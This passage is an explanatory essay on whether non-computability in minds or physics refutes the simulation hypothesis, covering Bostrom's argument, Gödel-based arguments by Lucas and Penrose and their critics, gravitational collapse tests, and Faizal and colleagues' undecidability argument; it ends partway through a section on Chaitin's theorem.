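# The non-computability objection to the simulation hypothesis

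## What does the simulation argument assume, and what does the objection deny?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that a computer somewhere is running a program, and that we and everything we observe are part of what it computes. The best-known argument about it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). It concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of their past, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The argument therefore does not conclude that the simulation hypothesis itself is true.

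The simulation argument assumes that a computer could run minds like ours. The non-computability objection holds that minds, or the physics beneath them, do something that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce, so no digital computer could be running us. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding is not computation, and in 2025 Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino argued from theorems in logic that the universe cannot be a simulation. Both arguments rely on undisputed results from the 1930s and on much less certain claims about nature.

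### From computing power to credence

Bostrom first estimates the computing power needed to simulate human minds. Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain, the junctions across which nerve cells signal to each other, by how often they fire gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for one mind. From this and a lower estimate based on the retina, he calculates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The factors he lists multiply to about ten times that, but his argument can tolerate a much larger error.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so a mature civilisation could run a huge number of ancestor-simulations with a small fraction of its resources.

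The rest is counting. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach maturity, f_I the fraction of mature civilisations with an interest in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilisation's one unsimulated history. The number of people per history cancels because an ancestor-simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies.

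Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity (f_P = 0.01), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each interested one runs a million (N = 1,000,000). The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Lower estimates of f_P and f_I make little difference, since N may be far larger than a million. The share of simulated observers stays low only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero, which leaves three possibilities: f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one.

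Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to what any one person should believe about themselves. If you know that a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then your credence (your degree of belief) that you are in a simulation should be x. In his analogy, 99% of the population carries some stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, so someone who has never taken a DNA test should be 99% confident of carrying it. The principle would not apply to a person with evidence of doing something that no simulated person could do, because that evidence would make their experiences less likely than other people's to be simulated.

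Bostrom himself stops short of the simulation hypothesis. He suggests spreading one's credence roughly evenly over the three possibilities.

### Substrate-independence

The formula does not show that simulated people would have experiences, so Bostrom also assumes substrate-independence, a view from the philosophy of mind. On this view, the right computational structure produces conscious experience whatever it is made of, including silicon as well as nerve cells. He needs only a weak form of the assumption, that a computer that copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance synapse by synapse, would in fact have experiences. This does not have to be a necessary truth, and he does not have to assume that every program that behaves like a person is conscious. Neurotransmitters and other chemicals smaller than a synapse may matter a great deal to thought, but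 he assumes that they affect experience only through their effect on the computation.

The simulation argument assumes that the brain's workings, so far as they bear on experience, amount to a computation that a computer could copy, and that a copy of this computation would have experiences. The non-computability objection denies the first assumption. It holds that the brain does something beyond any computation, so even a perfect copy of its computations would be incomplete. This is separate from the dispute over the second assumption, in which some philosophers accept that a computer could copy everything the brain computes but deny that the copy would feel anything.

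### What no computer can work out

Calling something non-computable requires an exact definition of computing, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of rules determines everything the machine does by giving, for each combination of state and symbol, the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with only two rules. In state one, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes to state two. In state two, it prints 1, moves right and goes back to state one. On a blank tape, it prints 010101 without end. Machines with other tables can add numbers or calculate the digits of π. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads any other machine's table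 off its tape and carries it out, much as an ordinary computer runs a program.

A function is computable if some Turing machine can work it out given unlimited time and tape. Some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. If a function is proved not to be computable, no bigger or faster machine would help. The Church–Turing thesis, to which nobody has found a counterexample, is that Turing machines can do everything a person could do by following a definite procedure with unlimited patience and paper.

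There are well-defined tasks that no Turing machine can do. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting does not solve it, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later.

To prove that no algorithm solves the problem, suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. H could then be used to write another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D runs H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever; if H answers no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H answered that it would not, and runs forever if H answered that it would stop. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable if, as here, no single algorithm answers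 all of them correctly, though any one of the questions may still be easy.

Five years before Turing's paper, Kurt Gödel had proved two theorems about the limits of proof in formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, shows that every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete.

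Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about what a system F can prove become statements of arithmetic, which F itself can express. He then constructed a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves that G holds if and only if F does not prove G. If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and from that the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, and so, by the equivalence, G is true. The second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, follows because F can prove that if F is consistent, then G holds. A proof within F that F is consistent would thus give a proof of G, which a consistent F cannot have.

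Gödel's result concerns provability in one formal system at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls it a common misunderstanding that he found truths nobody can prove. If G is added to F as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves G trivially but has a Gödel sentence of its own. Some interesting theories are complete, as Alfred Tarski showed for elementary Euclidean geometry. The word "undecidable" also has a second meaning in this setting. A single sentence is undecidable in a given formal system if the system neither proves nor refutes it.

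The two sets of results are closely related. If a formal system proved every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods, a machine could solve the halting problem by searching the system's proofs until it found a proof that a given program stops or a proof that it never does.

### From mathematics to physics

The Church–Turing thesis is about people following procedures with symbols, and it leaves open whether physical processes are limited to what Turing machines can compute. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the hypothesis that a Turing machine could simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy, using random numbers where the physics is random. Despite the name, it goes far beyond anything that Church and Turing proposed; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* classes some of the modern theses that share the name as "very distant relatives" of the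 original. To simulate a process here means to track approximately how it changes, as a weather model does. The thesis does not imply that the universe is itself a computer.

Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, call this the bold form of the thesis. They distinguish it from a modest form, which covers only physical systems that compute, and from a "super-bold" form, which adds that a Turing machine could answer every question about a system's behaviour, including open-ended ones such as whether the solar system is stable. They regard the bold thesis as an empirical hypothesis that nobody knows to be true or false, and they know of no empirical evidence against it.

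The physical Church-Turing thesis connects physics with the simulation hypothesis. Wolpert (2024) argues in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that if the thesis holds, no experiment could exclude the possibility that everything we can measure is the output of a program on a Turing machine. Wolpert does not assume that it holds in our universe. An objection based on physics needs the thesis to be false, which requires a non-computable process. No Turing machine could work out the later states of such a process from its earlier ones, even with unlimited time and memory.

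Many processes that seem beyond a computer's reach are still computable. Ordinary computers simulate many quantum processes too slowly to be practical. Quantum computers would be faster, but, as Michael Nielsen points out in *QUANTIZED*, they do not change which processes a computer can simulate in principle. People inside a simulation would not notice if it ran slowly. If the simulators' machine took a thousand years to compute one of our seconds, our clocks would still tick once in that second. Chaos does not make a process non-computable either. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail, because forecasters cannot measure that state precisely enough. Simulators choose the starting state, so they do not need to measure it.

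A random process can, in one sense, produce something that no Turing machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of someone who watches a radioactive sample forever, writing 1 for each interval in which an atom decays and 0 for each in which none does. Turing machines can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but there are too many infinite strings of 0s and 1s to number this way, so with probability one no Turing machine prints the sample's string. Yet nobody could use the sample to solve the halting problem, or to find the values of any other non-computable function chosen beforehand. A simulated world would also need only decays with the right statistics, not the exact string that another world produced. Wolpert allows for randomness by giving the machine an extra tape of random bits.

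A genuine case would look more like one that Ord imagines in *Hypercomputation*. In a universe that permits measurements of unlimited precision, a mineral occurs naturally in rods that all have the same length, and no Turing machine can generate the digits of that length. This would be a non-computable fact with the regularity of a law. The inhabitants might never find a mathematical use for it, but the objection requires only that nature contain something non-computable, not that anyone build a machine to exploit it.

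### The objection in numbered premises

With these terms in hand, the objection takes the following form.

1. Something in human minds, or in the physics of our universe, is non-computable.
2. A simulation that contained us would have to reproduce it.
3. Every possible simulator is a digital computer, which can compute no more than a Turing machine can.
4. Therefore we are not living in a simulation.

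The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Premise 3 is about the simulators' universe, whose physics may differ from ours. It rules out the simulators having a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that can compute what no Turing machine can, such as whether an arbitrary program halts.

Premise 1 combines two claims that threaten different parts of the reasoning. The claim that minds are non-computable threatens substrate-independence, because copying the brain's computation, at the level of synapses or any other, would leave something out. If the missing part is necessary for experiences like ours, as premise 2 requires in this version, ancestor-simulations would contain nobody with such experiences. The N in the formula has to count simulations whose inhabitants have experiences, so N and f_sim would both be zero, no matter how many civilisations matured or how much they wanted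 to rerun their history. All three of Bostrom's possibilities could then be false at once, so the simulation argument would fail along with the simulation hypothesis. Penrose's work supports this version with a case that begins from Gödel's theorems.

The non-computable process might instead lie somewhere in physics, with minds as computable as Bostrom takes them to be. This would not affect substrate-independence, but it would make a complete simulation of the universe impossible, as Faizal and his coauthors claim it is. Premise 2 matters much more in this case, because Bostrom's ancestor-simulations were never complete. He thought simulating a whole universe in full detail was infeasible and unnecessary.

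The version about minds implies the version about physics if brains are wholly physical, because some physics must then be non-computable too. The reverse doesn't hold, since we would learn nothing about minds from a non-computable process inside black holes, for example. Penrose's argument starts with what mathematicians can understand, but he looks for a wholly physical account of the mind, so he is committed to a claim about the laws of nature.

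## Does Penrose show that minds or physics are not computable?

Penrose made his case in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He holds that the physical action of the brain produces awareness and that no computer could properly simulate that action. He therefore disagrees with Bostrom, who assumes substrate-independence, and with philosophers such as John Searle. These philosophers deny that a simulated brain would be aware, but they accept that a computer could simulate one, on the grounds that the brain is a physical system that follows well-defined mathematical laws. Penrose (1990), summarising the first book, replies that a law can be mathematically well defined without being computable. On his view, a simulated brain would lack awareness and would also eventually behave differently from a real one.

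Penrose reaches this view by a chain of inferences. He takes Gödel's theorem to show that mathematical understanding is not algorithmic. Since mathematicians' brains are physical, he infers that some physics must be non-computable. He sees nothing suitable in the established laws, so he looks to the poorly understood border between quantum theory and the physics of everyday objects. He then looks for a structure in the brain that could use the non-computable physics he expects to find there. Most critics have attacked the first step, the argument from Gödel's theorem. In his reply to them, Penrose (1996) goes along with the idea that everything else depends on this step, although he also thinks there are reasons within physics to need a new theory.

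### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Turing discussed a version of the argument in 1950, calling it the "Mathematical Objection". The philosopher John Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Penrose later revived it in his books.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures a mathematician's reasoning, so that F proves exactly the mathematical statements that she could establish.
2. When she examines F, she sees that its Gödel sentence, G(F), is true.
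3. F does not prove G(F).
4. She can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, so F did not capture her reasoning.

F could be any formal system, and for any Turing machine that prints mathematical statements, there is a formal system that proves the same ones. If the argument works, no Turing machine matches the mathematician.

The main reply concerns step 2. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that conditional too, so the mathematician has no advantage so far. To conclude that G(F) is true, she must also know that F is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) accepts Penrose's more careful conclusion that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. He thinks this conclusion does not threaten artificial intelligence, because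 people might well run on a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot establish.

Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that the mathematician could check F piece by piece. She would recognise each axiom as true, and she would be unlikely to rely on rules of inference that she found dubious. Chalmers answers that F might be a simulation of her whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain process, and she would have no way to see that they were valid. Learning from brain scans that F described her would not help either, because she would then be using information from outside F, and it is no contradiction for F plus extra information to prove what F alone cannot.

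Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, formalised this reply. He gave axioms for an idealised mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every consequence of what she knows, and is never wrong. The logician William Reinhardt had shown that such axioms are consistent with her being equivalent to some Turing machine. Timothy Carlson later showed that she could even know that she was equivalent to one. But she could not know which machine it was. So no argument from these axioms can show that the mind is not a machine, and Koellner thinks the axioms cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed.

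Real mathematicians also make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that is allowed to make them. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his 2016 reply to Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he is very confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. The standard axioms of set theory also seem consistent to him, but he has no idea whether set theory with a very strong extra axiom is. A computer program could make these guesses using whatever fallible process he uses.

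Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that his argument is about what they could perceive in principle. This reply weakens the argument as an objection to the simulation hypothesis, because simulators would only have to reproduce real mathematicians, including their mistakes. Penrose concedes that it may seem reasonable to think that real mathematicians are computational even if the ideal they strive for is not. He finds it hard to explain how they could then come so close to that ideal, but this puzzle is much weaker than a proof that they are not computational.

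The philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly objected that a person says and does only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program would produce exactly that output. Penrose replied that a stored list of answers to every possible question would need exponentially more memory than the person has, and that whoever compiled it would already need to understand the mathematics. This is a good reply to a stored list, but Bostrom's simulators would compute the brain's activity step by step, and Penrose would need to show separately that such a computation would fail.

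### The second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which Chalmers thought most commentators had missed. It does not require the mathematician to inspect F. She supposes that F captures her reasoning and, since she trusts her reasoning, concludes on this supposition that F is sound. Now let F′ be F plus the axiom that F captures her reasoning. If the supposition is true, F′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. She reached this conclusion using only her own reasoning and the supposition, which together are exactly what F′ contains. Yet F′ cannot prove G(F′), so the supposition leads to a contradiction. The same would happen with any other formal system in place of F.

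Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this, but he argued that Penrose blames the wrong assumption for the contradiction. Suppose a reasoner is certain that her beliefs are consistent, and a sentence S is true if and only if she does not believe S. She can work out that believing S would make her beliefs inconsistent, so she concludes that she does not believe it. But that makes S true, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent. The argument doesn't require her to be a machine, so Chalmers concludes that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know our own reasoning is sound.

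Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner's conclusions are suitably restricted. In his argument, each conclusion states that a particular computation never stops. He imagines a reasoner who asserts all the true statements of this kind and nothing else. She can trust her own soundness without contradiction, because S is not one of these statements, so she never has to assert it.

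Whether this rescues the argument depends on how truth and provability apply to statements about truth and provability, since unrestricted use of these notions produces paradoxes like the liar. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formulated the argument in DTK, a system with rules for avoiding such paradoxes, and found it invalid there. DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine in arithmetic.

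Corradini and Galvan (2024) offer a partial defence in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*. They show that even if a formal system matched the mind on all of arithmetic, people could still know some statement outside pure arithmetic that the system could not derive, which they take as evidence that minds and machines differ. But their result leaves open that a machine could surpass the mind in arithmetic. It also relies on DTK's idealised rules for what people can know, so it does not identify anything a real person does that a computer could not.

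Copeland and colleagues think the Gödel argument rules out too much. An oracle machine, a kind of hypercomputer, is a Turing machine with an added operation that settles, for example, the halting problem. Oracle machines have Gödel-style limits of their own, so the same reasoning would show that mathematicians are not oracle machines either. Nor could they be the more powerful machines that settle the halting problem for oracle machines, and so on up a hierarchy of machines. Penrose accepts this and infers that the missing physical theory must lie beyond the whole hierarchy, or at least be different from it. Copeland and colleagues object that he has not made clear what physical account of the mind would then be possible.

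In the 2016 talk that Aaronson was replying to, Penrose seemed ready to do without Gödel's theorem and suggested an argument from evolution instead. He argued that an algorithm for producing mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors escape predators, so natural selection must have given us a general capacity to understand, which he holds to be non-algorithmic. Aaronson remarked that arguments that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Even if Penrose is right about evolution, a general capacity could itself be an algorithm, so the claim that it is non-algorithmic needs separate support.

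### The Riemann hypothesis

Syropoulos (2009), in *Can we debug the Universe?*, used the claim that minds outdo Turing machines directly against Bostrom. His argument relies on infinite searches instead of Gödel sentences. Fermat's last theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in non-zero whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A machine that checked every case would never finish, yet Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, so Syropoulos concluded that at least one mind had done what no Turing machine can. He also predicted that a human would eventually solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but that no Turing machine could.

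In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Claude runs on digital computers, which can compute only what a Turing machine can. Alpöge guided its approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His guidance was not essential in principle, because a simple program that generated every possible formal proof in turn and checked each one would eventually have found a proof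 of the hypothesis, though it might have taken longer than the age of the universe.

Syropoulos wrongly assumed that a machine can settle a claim about infinitely many cases only by checking them all. A machine can also use a finite proof, as Wiles did. And a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in the sense that applies to the halting problem, because one of two trivial machines, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

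Penrose's argument is unaffected, because it never depended on a particular open problem. He accepts that machines can find proofs within a formal system, but claims that no single system contains everything that mathematicians could come to see. One more theorem, however famous, does not affect that claim. Koellner had also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how hard it can be to know whether a formal system is consistent, because the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent with the hypothesis only if it is true. That example is now out of date, but similar ones would work.

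The proof does count against one of Penrose's supporting claims. He found it extremely hard to see how evolution, or people deliberately building an AI, could produce an algorithm with all of a mathematician's insight. Nobody has shown that Claude has all of that insight, but its part in the proof shows that engineers can build a program that contributes to mathematics at the highest level without using any non-computable physics.

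### Objective reduction

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being here and being there. The theory has two rules for how a superposition changes. The superposition evolves smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation until someone measures the particle, and then it collapses to a single outcome, with probabilities that the theory supplies. Penrose considers the two rules inconsistent and proposes objective reduction, in which superpositions collapse without an observer.

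The cause he suggests is gravity. In Einstein's theory mass curves space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places puts space-time into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that this is unstable and lasts for a time of about

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two distributions of mass. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the mass densities in the two states, then, up to a numerical factor that varies between versions,

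E_G = (G/2) ∬ [ρ₁(x) − ρ₂(x)] [ρ₁(y) − ρ₂(y)] / |x − y| dx dy

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. The more mass is displaced, and the further, the larger E_G becomes and the sooner the collapse.

For a water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, in a superposition of two well-separated places, E_G is about 1.4 × 10⁻³³ joules, so the superposition would last about 75 milliseconds. For a droplet ten times as wide, it would last less than a microsecond. The theory of consciousness that Penrose developed with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff often uses a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, which matches the period of brain rhythms at 40 cycles per second. That collapse time requires an E_G of about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ / 0.025, or 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

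These formulas are computable. A computer can approximate the integral as closely as anyone likes and then do one division, and Penrose writes that the decay time can be computed, at least in clear-cut cases. He makes a separate conjecture that which of the superposed states remains is non-computable, but he describes his reasons for it as "far from conclusive".

The physicist Lajos Diósi had already proposed a very similar model in which the outcome is random. A Turing machine with a supply of random numbers could simulate that model, so gravity could cause collapse exactly on Penrose's timescale without making physics non-computable. Random outcomes would not help a mathematician either, just as watching radioactive decay does not help anyone solve the halting problem. Penrose needs outcomes that depend systematically on mathematical truth, and he has no theory of how they would.

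### Tests of gravitational collapse

Experiments can test whether gravity causes collapse. In Diósi's model, repeated collapses jostle charged particles, which should emit faint radiation. Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), using a germanium detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under about 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. Over about two months they counted 576 photons in the relevant energy range, compared with about 506 expected from ordinary radioactivity.

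The model spreads the mass of each particle over a length, R₀, and predicts more radiation when R₀ is smaller. The low count therefore implies that R₀ is at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Penrose had suggested calculating R₀ from the quantum state of the particles, which for the germanium crystal gives about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly a tenth of the minimum. The experiment thus excluded the simplest version of the model, in which R₀ is not adjustable. In 2025 the XENON Collaboration, in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, used a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon to improve the best previous limit by a factor of five.

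Penrose has never committed himself to Diósi's account of how collapse happens, and these limits would not apply to a version without the jostling. Even a positive result would not have shown whether physics is computable. Penrose accepts that no experiment could directly show physics to be non-computable, any more than one could directly show it to be deterministic. Physicists would have to confirm a theory in other ways and then prove mathematically that it is non-computable, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet found such a theory.

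The proposal also needs superpositions to last long enough somewhere in the brain, and Penrose and Hameroff chose microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that their surroundings would destroy such superpositions in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far short of the 25 milliseconds the proposal needs, though Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules play a role in anaesthesia, but it does not show that they sustain superpositions.

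Copeland and colleagues regard the Gödel argument as a distraction from what they call Penrose's thesis, the claim that the brain's action is non-computable. They treat the thesis as an empirical hypothesis that could be true even if the Gödel argument fails, and that might not need new physics. But they know of "not a shred of empirical evidence" for it. Aaronson credits Penrose with being almost the only AI sceptic to name a physical property that would distinguish brains from computers. But he doubts that this property would explain consciousness, because a device that could solve the halting problem seems to him just as robotic as a Turing machine.

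## Do undecidability theorems show that the universe is not a simulation?

Penrose called his reasons for expecting a non-computable collapse far from conclusive. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim much more in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, arguing from theorems in logic that no algorithm could generate our universe. In their view, this makes the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". If they are right, the non-computability objection needs no experiment or new theory of collapse.

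### The argument

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts singularities at the centres of black holes and at the big bang, where its own description of spacetime breaks down. Faizal and his coauthors infer that spacetime is not fundamental. A theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has yet completed, would have to explain how spacetime emerges from something deeper. They represent this future theory as a formal system:

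F_QG = {L_QG, Σ_QG, R_alg}

L_QG is a formal language with symbols for things such as quantum states, fields and curvature. Σ_QG is a set of axioms that state the fundamental physical principles, and R_alg contains the standard rules of inference. Spacetime is not among the axioms, and facts about it must be derived as theorems.

The authors set four requirements for F_QG. Its axioms must be finite in number, or at least a program must be able to list them. It must be able to express basic arithmetic, since physicists will use it to calculate quantities such as entropy. It must be consistent. It must also be empirically complete, meaning it predicts all physical phenomena, from the smallest scales to the whole cosmos.

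Given the first three requirements, Gödel's theorems apply, so F_QG cannot prove certain truths, including its own consistency. The authors add Tarski's theorem that no such system can define truth for its own sentences. If F_QG had a formula True(x) that held of exactly the code numbers of its true sentences, Gödel's method would produce a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not True", which would be true if and only if it was not. They also cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which they take to mean that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable in F_QG. They conclude that no algorithm can determine certain physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.

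To capture these facts, they extend F_QG to a "meta-theory of everything", M_ToE. It contains a truth predicate T, which certifies sentences as true from outside F_QG and meets four conditions:

1. T certifies a sentence only if it holds in every model of F_QG, that is, in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms.
2. If F_QG proves a sentence φ, then "if φ, then T certifies φ" is an axiom about T.
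3. If T certifies both φ and "if φ, then ψ", it also certifies ψ.
4. No program can list all the sentences that T certifies.

The authors then propose that T is "actualized in nature", as the curved geometry of general relativity is. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it could reproduce at most what F_QG covers and would miss whatever depends on T. They conclude that the universe is not a simulation, because M_ToE produces it.

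### Proving facts about a process and running it

A formal system proves statements, whereas a simulation calculates one state after another. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, argues that Faizal and his coauthors confuse these two activities, and uses John Conway's Game of Life to show the difference. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives into the next generation if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next generation.

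A computer can apply these rules by counting neighbours. Yet some patterns in the game work as universal computers, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This limits what an observer can predict but does not stop the computer from calculating the next generation.

A computer can also run a program when a particular fact about it is unprovable. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a Turing machine with 7,910 states that Aaronson and Adam Yedidia designed in 2016. As far as anyone can tell, it runs forever, but the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that it does. A laptop could still run it for as long as anyone liked, because no step depends on knowing whether the machine will ever stop.

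The Game of Life therefore tests the argument. A formal theory of the game could be consistent, have finitely many axioms and express arithmetic. It would then have unprovable truths, as F_QG does. If such truths made a world impossible to simulate, no computer could run the Game of Life. A participant in *The Universe is No Simulation*, a forum thread started by fresh_42, remarked that nothing in the argument relies on quantum gravity, and that the authors could have written "Consequences of Undecidability for the Theory of Packing a Lunchbox" with the same structure.

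The fourth requirement, empirical completeness, also differs from completeness in Gödel's sense, which requires a theory to prove or refute every sentence in its language, including sentences about infinitely many cases. The rules of Life fix the state of every cell in every generation, although no formal theory of the game proves every truth about it. The companion essay *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) calls for a theory that describes phenomena at all scales, then cites Gödel's theorem as showing that no computational theory can be complete. The theorem rules out only completeness in Gödel's sense, so F_QG could meet all four requirements at once.

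Faizal and his coauthors also appeal to the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every fact has an explanation. They reason that if no algorithm can derive a fact, its explanation must be non-algorithmic. But a Life pattern might never settle down even though nobody can prove that it won't. The rules and the starting pattern would still explain each generation, and the fact that the pattern never settles down consists only of what happens in those generations, so it needs no non-algorithmic explanation.

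One of their examples of non-algorithmic understanding is Novikov's self-consistency principle, which allows a journey into the past only if it causes no contradictions. General relativity does not imply the principle, but physicists can add it as an axiom. Since they can always change a theory's axioms in this way, Romero (2026) concludes in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* that Gödel's theorem does not prevent them from axiomatising individual physical theories.

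### Undecidable problems in physics

The authors regard undecidable problems in physics as empirical support for M_ToE. The best known of these is the spectral gap problem, which concerns an N × N grid of quantum particles with a fixed rule for how neighbours interact. The spectral gap is the difference between the grid's lowest energy level and the next one up. Pérez-García's *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* defines the problem as deciding whether there is some c > 0 such that the gap is larger than c for all N.

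Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible interaction, whether the spectral gap persists. They built a universal Turing machine into the interactions, so that whether the gap persists depends on whether the machine halts.

For a grid of any given size, a computer can calculate the gap to any desired accuracy. A ten-by-ten grid of particles with two states each has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible configurations, so the calculation needs a matrix with 10³⁰ rows. That is too large to handle in practice, but it is finite. The theorem concerns what happens as the grid grows without limit, which simulators of a finite universe would never need to know.

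Thermalisation is the process by which a system settles into equilibrium, as milk spreads evenly through coffee. Faizal and his coauthors expect smooth spacetime to emerge in a similar way, so they attach importance to a 2021 proof by Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto that no algorithm can always determine whether a quantum system will thermalise. The undecidable question concerns an average over unlimited time. A computer simulating the system only has to calculate its state at each moment from its state the moment before, which it can do without knowing in advance whether the system will thermalise.

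Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 how a single particle bouncing between mirrors in a box could act as a universal computer. Almost any question about the particle's long-term behaviour is therefore undecidable, even though each bounce follows simple geometry.

These cases follow a general rule. As Perales-Eceiza and colleagues put it, an undecidable problem must "conceal an infinite somewhere", such as infinitely many instances, infinitely many particles or infinite precision. A problem with finitely many possible answers to check is always decidable. They add that undecidability belongs to the mathematical model, not the physical system, which may be finite. It can still show up in a finite system as surprising behaviour, but that behaviour remains computable in principle. Faizal and his coauthors cite this review as confirmation that undecidability pervades physics. The review does show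 that undecidable questions are common in physics, but it doesn't support the idea that physical processes have to resolve them.

Unprovable also does not mean uncomputable. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) concerns systems of many particles in which a single state gives every interaction its lowest possible energy. Its result is that some algorithm can correctly answer whether a system has this property at all sizes, even when the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove the answer.

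### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's theorem is about Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(s) of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million bits have a complexity of about a million because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

The theorem states that for every consistent formal system F of the kind Gödel considered, there is a number c such that F cannot prove, for any particular string, that the string's complexity is greater than c. Almost all strings do have a complexity greater than c, so there are true statements of this form that F cannot prove.

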